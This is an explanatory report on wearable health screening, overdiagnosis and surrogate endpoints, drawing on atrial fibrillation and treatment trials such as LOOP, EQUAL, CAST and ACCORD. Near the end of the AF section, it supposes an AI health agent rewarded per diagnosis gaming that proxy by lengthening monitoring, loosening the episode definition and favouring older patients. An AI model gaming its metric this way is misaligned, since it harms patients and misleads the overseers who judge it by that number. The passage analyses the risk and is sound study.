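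### Why survival rates mislead

Kyoto's survival rate measured the share of diagnosed children who lived. Suppose 100 children have neuroblastoma and 17 of them survive. Screening then finds another 200 children whose tumours would have disappeared on their own, and all of them live. The survival rate rises to 217 of 300, or 72%, but the same 83 children die. In Osaka, screening nearly tripled the number of diagnoses. Treatment also improved in those years, so overdiagnosis may not explain the whole rise in Kyoto, but we can't tell from the survival rate alone how much each contributed.

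Early detection can raise survival rates through lead-time bias, even when every cancer is dangerous. Suppose a man dies of cancer at 70. If his symptoms led to a diagnosis at 67, he survived for three years. If a scan had found the cancer at 62, he would have survived for eight years and been counted as a five-year survivor, even though he died on the same day.

Length bias arises because slow diseases are easier to catch. Suppose fast and slow tumours are equally common, and a scan can detect the fast ones for three months before symptoms start and the slow ones for four years. A yearly scan will catch a quarter of the fast tumours and all the slow ones, so 80% of the tumours it finds will be slow. Patients diagnosed by scan will live longer than patients diagnosed from symptoms, even if early treatment has no benefit. A sensor worn all day would miss fewer fast cases, which would reduce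 this bias, but it would find slow diseases earlier, which would add to lead-time bias.

Reducing overdiagnosis can make death rates among patients look worse. Kim and colleagues calculated thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patients per year of follow-up. The rate fell from 1.94 for people diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. The researchers worried that doctors had begun to overlook dangerous cancers.

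If 45% of patients disappear from the statistics because nobody diagnoses their harmless tumours any more, the death rate among diagnosed patients rises from 0.76 to about 1.4 with no change in the number of deaths. Follow-up also ended in 2019, so the most recent patients were followed for only their first year or two, when the most aggressive cancers kill. The data did not include tumour stage, so missed cancers could also have contributed. A company that judged its health agent by the death rate among diagnosed users could see a similar rise if overdiagnosis stopped.

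### What repetition does to false positives

The Japanese program tested each baby once. A watch can repeat a check every day, and small error rates then add up.

Suppose 100,000 people wear a watch that checks for a condition that 500 of them (0.5%) have. The check has a sensitivity of 90%, so it alerts 90% of the people with the condition, and a specificity of 99%, so it gives no alert to 99% of the people without it. Checking everyone once produces 450 true alerts and 995 false ones. The check's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is therefore 31%.

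Suppose the watch runs the check every month for a year and each result is independent of the others. Nearly all of the 500 people with the condition will get an alert during the year. A healthy person has an 89% chance (0.99 to the 12th power) of getting through the year without a false alarm, so about 11,300 healthy people get at least one. Only 4% of the people alerted during the year have the condition. With daily checks, 97% of healthy wearers would get a false alarm within a year.

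The monthly alerts are as accurate as before. Over the year, 5,400 are true and 11,940 are false, so 31% are correct. A company could truthfully advertise that figure even though 96% of the users it had alerted were healthy.

Real errors are not independent. If harmless extra heartbeats trigger a false alarm in January, they will probably trigger another in February. At the extreme, the same 995 healthy people would get all the false alarms, no matter how many checks were run. Reality presumably lies between this extreme and full independence. Suppose half of the false alarms come from people who trigger one at every check, and the software can never detect half of the cases it misses. After 12 checks, 6,300 healthy people would have received an alert, and 7% of all the people alerted would have the condition.

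Monitoring more metrics produces more false alarms. With ten unrelated metrics, each checked monthly at 99% specificity, 70% of healthy wearers would get at least one false alarm in a year. The true figure would be lower because actual metrics are correlated. One bad night, for example, can affect heart rate, heart rate variability and the sleep score together. Each metric may also detect a different disease, which adds true alerts.

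Designers can also use repeated checks to filter out false alarms, by having the agent wait for several positive results before it alerts anyone. The table shows how many people get an alert under each rule.

| Rule for alerting | Independent errors | Half of errors persistent |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 450 true, 995 false (31% correct) | 450 true, 995 false (31% correct) |
| Any of 12 checks positive | 500 true, 11,300 false (4% correct) | 475 true, 6,300 false (7% correct) |
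| At least 3 of 12 positive | 500 true, 20 false (96% correct) | 475 true, 500 false (49% correct) |

Waiting for three positive checks removes almost all the false alarms if errors are independent, but it works less well if the same people keep getting false positives. The delay may also matter if the condition is urgent.

Another kind of evidence, the wearer's own answers, can catch some persistent errors. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) tested software that asks the wearer questions before it issues an alert. Over 60 days, a simple model based on a fitness tracker predicted 47 migraines, and 29 of those predictions were false alarms. Asking an average of about three questions per prediction cut the false alarms to two, while the share of migraines detected fell only from 92% to 89%. The test had a single participant, and migraine suits this method unusually well because people can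 feel one coming on. They can't answer questions about an irregular heart rhythm that they don't notice.

### True alerts that help nobody

Suppose that 200 of the 500 people with the condition would never have fallen ill from it. The sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value stay the same, because a doctor who investigates will correctly confirm the condition in all 500. If the watch detects harmless and harmful cases equally well, only 270 of the 450 true alerts from a single check go to people who could benefit from treatment. That is 19% of all alerts, compared with the 31% that are correct. Waiting for repeated positive checks does not solve this, because a harmless condition can show up month after month.

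An agent trained on diagnoses is rewarded equally for finding one of the 200 and one of the other 300. Training it to miss fewer cases could make overdiagnosis worse, since the cases it still misses are probably mild. More diagnostic data will not help, because the data would have to show who would have fallen ill without treatment, and nobody can observe that in someone who has been treated. Following patients for years could also mislead the training, because most of the 200 would do well and be counted as successes.

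### How real devices compare

Joung, Krittayaphong and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS) Guidelines (Part I)*, list the accuracy of devices that screen for atrial fibrillation (AF). One is the Zenicor, a handheld ECG recorder used in STROKESTOP, a large screening trial. Its software detected 98% of AF, but only 2.8% of its positive results were correct. For a Samsung watch, 98% of positive results were correct, mostly because researchers had tested it on a very different group, about half of whom had AF, judging by its figures.

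The last column of the table shows the share that would be correct if 0.5% of the people tested had AF, as in the worked example.

| Device | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct positives in the study | Correct positives if 0.5% have AF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenicor II (handheld ECG) | 98% | 88.2% | 2.8% | 4% |
| AliveCor Kardia (handheld ECG) | 75% | 98% | 65% | 16% |
| Samsung Gear Fit 2 (optical watch sensor) | 94% | 98% | 98% | 19% |

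The guidelines accept a single-lead ECG as evidence of AF if a doctor has reviewed it. The doctor should therefore catch most of the Zenicor's errors before they lead to treatment, though the review takes time. A health agent that acted on the software's reading would skip that review.

Published accuracy figures can also leave out failed recordings. In a study of an ECG band for the Apple Watch, the software could not interpret 34% of recordings, and the researchers excluded these before calculating a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 84%.

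### Lower thresholds and personal baselines

Doctors and companies can also change who counts as ill. A 2010 Korean guideline recommended a needle biopsy for thyroid nodules larger than 5 mm, whereas the usual threshold is 10 mm. Small changes in a threshold can affect many people, because most readings lie close to the average. If a measurement follows a bell curve, a threshold two standard deviations above the average flags 2.3% of people, and lowering it to 1.5 standard deviations flags 6.7%.

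Lowering the threshold adds people with milder readings, who usually have less to gain from treatment. A drug that cuts the risk of a stroke by a quarter lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by one, but people at either level of risk face the side effects.

With enough measurements, almost anyone can be classed as a patient. *Precision prevention and the temporal disruption of evidence* (Green, Haase and Spalletta, 2025) discusses a pilot study called P100, which collected detailed health data from 108 people without symptoms and gave them lifestyle coaching. Every participant had a risk factor or a "predisease" such as prediabetes. The study had no control group, so it could not establish whether the labels or the coaching helped them. Green and colleagues object that wellness companies sell such monitoring before gathering the evidence for it, whereas researchers in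 Quebec gathered the evidence first.

Wearables also set thresholds based on each person's own past readings. This can prevent some false alarms, for example in an athlete whose heart rate is naturally low. But if an agent flags the most extreme 1% of each person's days, every wearer gets three or four alerts a year, however healthy they are.

Personal baselines also remove lasting differences between people and leave mostly day-to-day variation, so the remaining errors are closer to independent. As a result, acting on a single alert is riskier, but waiting for several alerts is more effective.

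### What population records leave out

Rising diagnoses with flat deaths do not prove overdiagnosis. If a disease became twice as common while better treatment halved the share of patients who died, diagnoses would double and deaths would stay flat even if none of the cases were harmless. Druszcz and colleagues also list ageing populations, changes in how doctors classify tumours, and incomplete registries as other explanations. The fall in Korean diagnoses and the unscreened regions in Quebec and Germany make these explanations unlikely for the two cancers, but few other conditions have evidence of this kind.

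Deaths may also be too rare to reveal a modest benefit. In Quebec, the neuroblastoma death rate was 1.11 times that of unscreened children in Ontario, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 1.92, so the data were compatible with anything from 36% fewer deaths to 92% more. Death records also don't show benefits such as milder symptoms or less aggressive treatment.

It is also uncertain how far these results apply to the conditions wearables detect. Most small thyroid cancers never need treatment, whereas blood thinners can prevent strokes in people with AF. Finding AF early could therefore help more people than finding small tumours did, but it could also add to overdiagnosis. Researchers have studied which effect is larger by randomly assigning people to monitoring or usual care.

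## Randomized trials of monitoring for atrial fibrillation

The case for early detection is stronger for atrial fibrillation (AF) than for most silent conditions. During AF, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, so blood pools there and can form a clot that travels to the brain and causes a stroke. Blood thinners (anticoagulants) prevent most of these strokes in patients whose AF is diagnosed in routine care. Many people never notice their AF, so it seems reasonable to expect that finding more of it would prevent more strokes.

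Most of the large smartwatch studies could not test whether monitoring prevents strokes. The Apple Heart Study, which had 419,297 participants according to *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation*, had no comparison group. A randomized trial can test this because researchers count strokes in everyone assigned to monitoring and everyone assigned to usual care, whether or not they turn out to have AF. This avoids lead-time and length bias, and researchers can also count bleeding caused by the treatment.

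### Trials that looked for AF

The most intensive monitoring took place in LOOP, a Danish trial of 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke, such as high blood pressure or diabetes. Doctors implanted a recorder under the skin of 1,501 participants and recommended an anticoagulant after any AF episode of six minutes or more. The other 4,503 received usual care.

In the LOOP trial, reported in 2021, doctors diagnosed AF in 31.8% of the monitored group and 12.2% of the control group over a little more than five years. Anticoagulants were started by 29.7% of the monitored group and 13.1% of the control group. Strokes, or clots that lodged elsewhere in the body, occurred in 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the control group (hazard ratio 0.80, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05). The data were therefore compatible with anything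 from a 39% lower rate of these events to a 5% higher one. Major bleeding was somewhat more common in the monitored group (4.3% against 3.5%; hazard ratio 1.26, interval 0.95 to 1.69), though this difference could also have been due to chance.

STROKESTOP, in Sweden, used much lighter monitoring. Researchers invited about half of the 75- and 76-year-olds in two regions to record a handheld ECG twice a day for two weeks. Around half of those invited took part, and 3% of the participants had undiagnosed AF. More than 90% of the participants with untreated AF then started an anticoagulant. The main outcome, as listed in Physician's Weekly, combined strokes, clots elsewhere, bleeding that led to a hospital stay, and death. Over a median of 6.9 years, 31.9% of the invited group had one of these events, compared with 33.0% of the control group (hazard ratio 0.96, interval 0.92 to 1.00).

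Joung and colleagues, in their 2026 Asia-Pacific guidelines, call this a marginal reduction. One event was avoided for every 91 people invited. The combined outcome included bleeding, so the result already accounts for one of the main harms of treatment. But it does not show that the benefit came from preventing strokes.

The people who ignored the invitation also diluted the result. If they had the same risk as the participants, a 4% reduction across everyone invited would mean a reduction of about 8% among those screened. Comparing only the participants with the control group would not correct for this fairly, because people who accept screening tend to be healthier, as with the families who took part in Japan's neuroblastoma program.

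In STROKESTOP II, the same Swedish group then used NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to decide which 75- and 76-year-olds should have prolonged ECG screening. According to Joung and colleagues, this strategy neither found more AF than usual care nor prevented strokes. However, Healio's *Mass ECG screening for atrial fibrillation in older adults* (2024) reports that the marker's level may indicate who does not need screening.

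In the United States, GUARD-AF tested a patch that records heart rhythm for two weeks in primary care patients aged 70 or over. The trial planned to enrol 52,000 people but stopped at 11,905 because of the pandemic. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 5.0% of the patch group and 3.3% of the usual-care group, and 4.2% and 2.8%, respectively, started an anticoagulant. After a median of 15 months, 0.7% of the patch group and 0.6% of the usual-care group had been admitted to hospital with a stroke. The hazard ratio was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.75, which is too wide to exclude either a useful benefit or a serious harm. Hospital admissions for bleeding were about equally common in the two groups (1.0% with the patch and 1.1% with usual care; confidence interval for the hazard ratio 0.60 to 1.26).

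A British trial, AMALFI, sent a similar patch by post. The American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025) reports that the 5,040 participants had an average age of 78 and that 19% had already had a stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. In *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation*, Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues tested whether a single fortnight of monitoring would still make a difference in the long run. After two and a half years, doctors had diagnosed AF in 6.8% of the patch group and 5.4% of the others. Ordinary care had closed most of the early gap in diagnoses, so it took about 70 patches to produce one additional diagnosis. Strokes affected 2.7% of the patch group and 2.5% of the others. More than half of the newly detected AF was low-burden, meaning that the patient was in AF for only a small share of the time.

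### A trial with a consumer watch

EQUAL is the closest of these trials to what a health agent would do. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 437 patients at two Dutch hospitals, all aged 65 or over and at raised risk of stroke. Half wore an Apple Watch for six months. If the watch alerted them to an irregular pulse or they felt symptoms, they recorded a 30-second ECG, which two cardiac nurses reviewed within a day. Doctors diagnosed AF in 21 of the 219 watch wearers (9.6%) and 5 of the 218 other patients (2.3%), a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.7).

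According to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL*, all five patients diagnosed with AF in the usual-care group had symptoms, whereas 12 of the 21 in the watch group did not. The watch therefore found AF that usual care was missing, but it also often gave false positives. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that 37 people had at least one watch ECG initially labelled as AF, and only 20 of them had it. An agent that started treatment based on the label alone would have put 17 people without AF on an anticoagulant.

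Every patient with a confirmed diagnosis started an anticoagulant, but the trial was far too small and short to show whether the drug helped them. One person in the watch group had a stroke and one died of cardiovascular disease, while two people in the other group had heart attacks.

Two much larger trials should be more informative. Heartline enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over and assigned three quarters of them to a watch and the rest to none, according to *The Heartline Experience*. Its results were due at the American College of Cardiology's meeting in March 2026. SAFER, which uses a handheld ECG, has over 89,000 participants at 197 general practices in England, according to NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Cambridge-led study becomes largest randomised atrial fibrillation screening trial ever undertaken* (2025). Its design prevents non-participants from diluting the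 result, as they did in STROKESTOP. SAFER has not reported results, and its investigators expect follow-up to finish in 2027.

### Treating AF that only a device has found

Monitoring can prevent strokes only if the additional people it finds benefit from treatment. Two trials tested this in patients whose pacemakers or other implanted devices had recorded AF episodes that never showed up on an ordinary ECG. NOAH-AFNET 6 compared the anticoagulant edoxaban with a placebo in 2,536 patients, and the investigators stopped it early, partly because of safety concerns. ARTESiA compared apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 patients whose longest episode had lasted between six minutes and 24 hours. Patients in both trials were in their late seventies on average.

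| Per 1,000 patient-years | Anticoagulant | Comparison | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAH-AFNET 6: ischaemic strokes | 9 | 11 | 0.79 (0.45 to 1.39) |
| NOAH-AFNET 6: major bleeds | 21 | 10 | 2.10 (1.30 to 3.38) |
| ARTESiA: strokes and other clots | 8 | 12 | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.88) |
| ARTESiA: major bleeds | 17 | 9 | 1.80 (1.26 to 2.57) |

The two trials are consistent, although only ARTESiA showed a statistically clear effect on strokes. Joung and colleagues cite a combined analysis in which anticoagulants cut the risk of stroke by about 32% and raised the risk of major bleeding by about 62%. They estimate that for every 1,000 patient-years, the drugs prevented roughly 3 strokes and caused 7 to 16 major bleeds. The lower bleeding figure is more plausible. A 62% increase would add 16 bleeds only if about 26 per 1,000 patients had a major bleed each year without the drug,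 and the rate in both trials was around 10.

Even if treatment causes 7 bleeds for every 3 strokes it prevents, it may be worthwhile for some patients, since a stroke is usually worse than a bleed. In ARTESiA, apixaban roughly halved the number of disabling or fatal strokes, and most of the bleeding was in the gut, where doctors can usually treat it. A patient who dreads a stroke and has no history of bleeding could reasonably take the drug, while one with a history of stomach ulcers could reasonably refuse it. Joung and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

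SINGLE-AF gave a more encouraging result in younger patients. Researchers in South Korea assigned 1,803 people with AF and an intermediate risk of stroke to an anticoagulant or to none. The patients were 60 years old on average and scored 1 (men) or 2 (women) on the CHA2DS2-VASc scale, which adds up points for age, sex, heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and earlier strokes. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported that after two years, 0.5% of the treated group had suffered a stroke, another clot, a major bleed or a cardiovascular death, compared with 1.5% of the untreated group. That is about 5 fewer events per 1,000 patient-years. Bleeding was no more common with treatment (0.3% against 0.5%).

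The result depends on very few events. American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* counts 3 strokes in the treated group and 10 in the other. The hazard ratio for the combined outcome was 0.31, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.94. That interval corresponds to about 4 events against 13, and one more event in the treated group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. Everyone also knew who was taking the drug, and touchCARDIO relays a concern that many untreated patients took antiplatelet drugs, a group that includes aspirin, which may have influenced the comparison.

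It is also unclear how far SINGLE-AF applies to someone whose watch has detected a few minutes of AF. In an editorial on SINGLE-AF, Paulus Kirchhof, who led NOAH-AFNET 6, wrote that anticoagulants "may be encouraged" for people with AF and one risk factor, but that patients with a low burden may do better with no therapy.

### Why short episodes carry less risk

An episode of atrial fibrillation (AF) that lasts a few minutes gives blood less time to clot than one that lasts for days. ASSERT, a study of 2,580 people with pacemakers or implanted defibrillators, supports this, since only episodes longer than 24 hours were associated with a clearly higher risk of stroke than having no AF.

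The way doctors find AF also affects which patients they diagnose. Suppose 1,000 people are in AF half of the time and another 1,000 are in AF for six minutes a day, or 0.4% of the time. A ten-second ECG at a clinic will catch about 500 people from the first group and 4 from the second, so 99% of the diagnosed patients have heavy AF. An implanted recorder will find all 2,000, and only half of them have heavy AF. This is length bias again, so patients with AF on a clinic record differ as a group from those with AF in a watch's history, even when both diagnoses are correct.

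Stroke rates are correspondingly lower in device-detected AF. Joung and colleagues cite cohorts in Korea and Taiwan in which 3.3% to 3.4% of AF patients without anticoagulants had an ischaemic stroke each year. In device-detected AF the rate was 1.1% to 1.2%. The comparison is rough, since the patients came from different countries and years and many of those with devices were taking aspirin. But the device patients were old and had several other risk factors, which should have made their stroke rate higher than the average AF patient's.

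AF may also be partly a sign of a diseased heart and arteries, which can cause strokes in other ways. Of the 51 people in ASSERT who had a stroke or another clot, only 4 had an episode of AF in the month before. If AF itself were the main cause, more of the strokes should have come soon after an episode.

Longer monitoring widens the difference between the two kinds of AF because it adds mostly people with rare episodes. Joung and colleagues describe a Chinese program in which people with an average age of about 35 wore Huawei watches that checked their pulse continuously. The share with detected AF rose from 0.10% after two weeks to 0.83% after a year and 1.58% by the third year. Few people of that age have the other risk factors that would justify an anticoagulant, and the guidelines recommend none for patients whose yearly stroke risk is below 1%.

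### A poor proxy, or trials that were too small

The trials can support the view that detecting AF is a poor proxy for preventing strokes. LOOP more than doubled diagnoses, GUARD-AF raised them by half and AMALFI by a quarter, but none clearly reduced strokes. The results of NOAH-AFNET 6 and ARTESiA suggest that this is because each extra diagnosis leads to a treatment with a small benefit and a somewhat larger risk of bleeding. Joung and colleagues conclude that the effect of prolonged monitoring on major outcomes "remains uncertain", and that nobody has shown that consumer devices reduce strokes.

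The other view is that the trials were too small to detect a benefit. LOOP's best estimate was a 20% reduction, which would be a very good result if real. T. Jared Bunch, a cardiologist on Heartline's executive committee, told TCTMD that with one in ten high-risk patients diagnosed within six months, doctors should be able to improve survival and reduce AF-related illness.

The treatment trials suggest that LOOP was too small to detect the small reduction in strokes they would predict. Monitoring in LOOP put an extra 166 people per 1,000 on an anticoagulant. Those 166 people could have had at most about 890 years of treatment in total over the whole follow-up. If the drugs worked as they did in NOAH-AFNET 6 and ARTESiA, that much treatment would have prevented about 3 strokes and caused about 6 major bleeds per 1,000 people monitored. The usual-care group had 56 strokes or other clots per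 1,000. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 90,000 people in each group to show a fall from 56 to 53, and only 1,501 people in LOOP had the recorder.

LOOP was much too small to detect the expected benefit, mainly because that benefit was small. A larger trial of the same strategy might well confirm that it prevents strokes and still leave doctors unsure whether to use it. The benefit in SAFER could be larger than this calculation implies, because a handheld ECG recorded a few times a day mostly catches people who are in AF much of the time, and they have more to gain from treatment than the average patient whose AF is found by an implanted recorder.

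The stronger argument for watches is about whom to monitor. A later analysis of ARTESiA divided patients by CHA2DS2-VASc score. In patients with scores above 4, apixaban prevented about 13 strokes or other clots per 1,000 patient-years and caused about 7 major bleeds. In those with scores below 4, it prevented about 1 and caused about 3. Both groups had the same kind of AF, found in the same way, and the difference came from the patients' other characteristics.

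The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that screening could help people aged 65 to 74 more than the very old, because the younger group bleeds less, sees doctors less often and has more years to lose to disability. This hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the ARTESiA analysis, because the CHA2DS2-VASc scale gives more points to people over 75. A 70-year-old with high blood pressure, diabetes and an earlier stroke would be a good candidate by both age and score, while a healthy 66-year-old with a new watch would have much less to gain.

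Screening people at low risk is also inefficient. Joung and colleagues cite a review of one-off ECG checks in which screening found one new treatable case per 83 people aged 65 or over, but only one per 1,089 people under 60. They also cite a model of Taiwanese 75-year-olds, which predicted that checking 10,000 people once with a handheld device would prevent 45 strokes. No randomized trial has yet shown that one-off checks improve patient outcomes.

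Some guidelines go further than this evidence justifies. The Asia-Pacific guidelines give their strongest recommendation to targeted screening of everyone aged 75 or over, and of people aged 65 or over with other risk factors or sleep apnoea. The stated purpose is "earlier detection of AF", which the trials support. European guidelines recommend screening similar groups, though Michiel Winter, the senior investigator of EQUAL, told TCTMD that they give no explicit instructions for doing so. The US Preventive Services Task Force concluded in 2022 that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against screening. The disagreement is partly about whether finding AF should count as a success before anyone has shown that doing so prevents strokes.

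### What an agent rewarded for finding AF would have scored

None of these trials tested an AI agent, but their results can illustrate how one would have scored if a company had rewarded it for each new case of AF detected and it had chosen the monitoring in each trial. The table compares that score with the change in strokes, both per 1,000 people monitored. The ranges come from the trials' 95% intervals.

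| Trial | Extra people diagnosed with AF | Change in strokes |
|---|---|---|
| LOOP (implanted recorder) | 196 | 11 fewer (22 fewer to 3 more), including other clots |
| EQUAL (Apple Watch) | 73 | Too few to compare (one stroke against none) |
| GUARD-AF (two-week patch) | 17 | 1 more (2 fewer to 5 more), hospital stays only |
| AMALFI (two-week patch by post) | 14 | 2 more (6 fewer to 13 more) |

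The agent would have scored better than usual care in every trial in the table. A dashboard of anticoagulant prescriptions would have looked just as good, since every patient diagnosed in EQUAL started an anticoagulant. But the best estimate showed fewer strokes with monitoring only in LOOP, and even there the agent would have collected about 18 rewards for each stroke or clot it may have prevented. In STROKESTOP II, it would have earned no extra reward.

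These results are not reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* uses the term, because the patients did not clearly do worse than under usual care. But the number of diagnoses greatly overstated the benefit. A company that saw only the diagnoses would have concluded that the recorder in LOOP was a great success, while doctors were still debating whether it did any good.

An agent that could change its own methods would have easy ways to raise the score further. It could monitor people for years instead of weeks, which would mostly add people with rare episodes. It could also count shorter episodes. LOOP required six minutes of AF and EQUAL only 30 seconds, so changing the definition could add diagnoses without any new recordings. And it would monitor 85-year-olds before 67-year-olds because AF is more common at 85, although the older patients are also more likely to bleed.

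## Randomized trials of treating a measured number

A health agent that finds an abnormal reading can try to correct it, as doctors have done for decades with drugs and machines. Researchers have run randomized trials of correcting several readings that biosensors can now take at home: extra heartbeats, breathing pauses during sleep, blood sugar, heart rate and blood pressure. Treatment improved the number in all the trials described below. Some patients lived longer as a result, while others died at more than twice the usual rate.

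### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. A chest patch or a watch with an ECG can record them. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

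The investigators first gave each of 2,309 patients one of three drugs and used a portable ECG to check whether it suppressed their extra beats. It did in 1,727 patients, who were then randomly assigned to continue on the drug or switch to a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), which means the drugs killed about one in every 22 people who took them.

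CAST is a real case of the surrogate paradox, because the drugs harmed people whose readings had responded to them. The usual explanation is that the drugs slow the electrical signal that triggers each heartbeat. In muscle that is scarred or short of blood, a slow signal can circle back and start a fatal rhythm. This may be only part of the explanation, because the drugs also seemed to increase deaths from other heart problems (17, against 5 on placebo), mostly from shock after another heart attack.

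Nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so an agent monitoring these patients for side effects would have had no warning before the deaths began.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied CAST's results too broadly, to patients with other heart diseases who were not in the trial. Flecainide is still a standard treatment for some people with atrial fibrillation and otherwise healthy hearts.

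### Breathing pauses and two ventilators

Some watches now estimate breathing disturbances during sleep, which sleep clinics measure by counting pauses and shallow breaths per hour. In central sleep apnoea, which is common in heart failure, the pauses occur because the brain briefly stops signalling the body to breathe. Heart failure patients with central sleep apnoea tend to die sooner than those without it.

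CANPAP, a trial in 258 such patients, tested a mask that delivers air at a steady pressure. According to *Sleep-Disordered Breathing*, the mask reduced pauses in breathing by 21 an hour, against 2 in the control group. It also improved the heart's pumping, the distance patients could walk in six minutes, and the level of a stress hormone in their blood, but it did not improve survival. An agent that combined all four measurements into one score would have predicted this no better than an agent that counted only pauses.

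The investigators then looked separately at the patients whose pauses had fallen below 15 an hour. These patients were much less likely than the control group to die or need a heart transplant (hazard ratio 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.97). Bradley, Logan and colleagues explain in *Adaptive servo-ventilation for sleep-disordered breathing* that this result led researchers to expect that a device that eliminated the pauses would save lives.

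Adaptive servo-ventilation, which uses a mask ventilator that adjusts its pressure as the patient's breathing changes, seemed to be that device. SERVE-HF tested it in 1,325 patients with heart failure and mainly central apnoea, and *Adaptive Servo-Ventilation for Central Sleep Apnea in Systolic Heart Failure* (2015) reports that treated patients averaged only 6.6 pauses an hour after a year. But the death rate was higher with the ventilator, at 34.8% compared with 29.3% without it over a median of 31 months, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Treatment of Sleep-Disordered Breathing With Predominant Central Sleep Apnea by Adaptive Servo-Ventilation* (2015). The rate of cardiovascular death was also higher, at 29.9% compared with 24.0%, and patients' symptoms and quality of life did not improve. ResMed, a ventilator manufacturer, helped fund the trial, so commercial bias is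 an unlikely explanation for the result.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Intersection of Cardiology and Sleep Medicine*, a 2026 review, suggests that the air pressure may have strained the circulation and that an outdated control algorithm may have contributed. Most of the additional deaths were sudden, which points to a dangerous heart rhythm. However, *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients* compared overnight ECGs from 312 participants and found similar numbers of arrhythmias in both groups.

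Bradley and colleagues tested a different ventilator in the ADVENT-HF trial. Its minimum pressure when the patient breathed in was half that of the SERVE-HF machine, which should make it less likely to cause over-breathing. Breathing pauses fell from about 43 an hour to between 3 and 4. Deaths did not rise, with 76 among the 356 treated patients and 88 among the 375 others (hazard ratio 0.89, interval 0.66 to 1.21). In patients with mainly central apnoea, the hazard ratio was 0.74, compared with 1.28 in SERVE-HF. An agent that judged the two machines by breathing pauses would have rated both as successful.

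Bradley and colleagues think the machines explain most of the difference. But their patients were also younger and less ill, and they recruited only 198 of the planned 430 patients with central apnoea. The interval for deaths among those patients was 0.44 to 1.23, which overlaps with SERVE-HF's (1.06 to 1.55). Randerath, Schiza and colleagues (2025), in *European Respiratory Society and European Sleep Research Society statement*, concluded that current devices do not worsen major cardiovascular outcomes. Two members of that group had also served on ADVENT-HF's steering committee.

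### Blood sugar in type 1 and type 2 diabetes

Doctors judge blood sugar over roughly the past three months by A1C, the percentage of haemoglobin with sugar attached. Software for continuous glucose monitors can estimate A1C from sensor readings.

The strongest evidence for lowering A1C comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which followed 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 13 to 39 at the start, for an average of 6.5 years. Half took insulin once or twice a day. The others injected it at least three times a day or used a pump, and adjusted the dose after frequent finger-prick tests. Their A1C fell to about 7%, compared with 9% in the first group. Intensive treatment cut the risk of developing diabetic eye disease by 76% and slowed its progression by 54% in people who already had it. It also reduced kidney and nerve damage, but made severe low blood sugar about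 three times as common.

The DCCT investigators judged eye disease from photographs and early kidney damage from urine tests, which are arguably surrogates too. But they also followed the participants for decades, and people from the intensive group had 57% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and eventually a lower death rate overall. These results are a large part of the case for automated insulin delivery.

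*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) describes ACCORD, a trial in 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average age was 62, and 35% had already had a cardiovascular event. Doctors aimed for an A1C below 6.0% in half of the patients and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the rest, and achieved medians of 6.4% and 7.5%. They stopped the intensive treatment after 3.5 years because 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the other (hazard ratio 1.22, interval 1.01 to 1.46).

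Few of the deaths were attributable to low blood sugar, according to NEJM Journal Watch, although it was more common with intensive treatment. *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* reports that 10.5% of the intensive group had an episode that required medical help, compared with 3.5% of the others. *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (2010) found that the excess deaths were associated with A1C that stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. Aiming for a low A1C increased deaths in the trial, even though patients with lower A1C were less likely to die.

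One possible explanation is that patients whose A1C did not fall were sicker or missed doses. Another is that their doctors kept adding drugs. A health agent programmed to increase treatment until a reading reaches its target would treat these patients most aggressively.

The patients' stage of disease may explain much of the contrast with the DCCT. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality in Individuals with Type 2 Diabetes* contrasts ACCORD and two similar trials with UKPDS, an older British trial of newly diagnosed patients. Intensive treatment in UKPDS reduced cardiovascular disease in the long run. In the other three trials, whose participants had longstanding diabetes, it reduced damage to small blood vessels but had no clear effect on the combined cardiovascular outcome. A1C can therefore be a good surrogate for eye disease but a poor one for death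 in the same patient.

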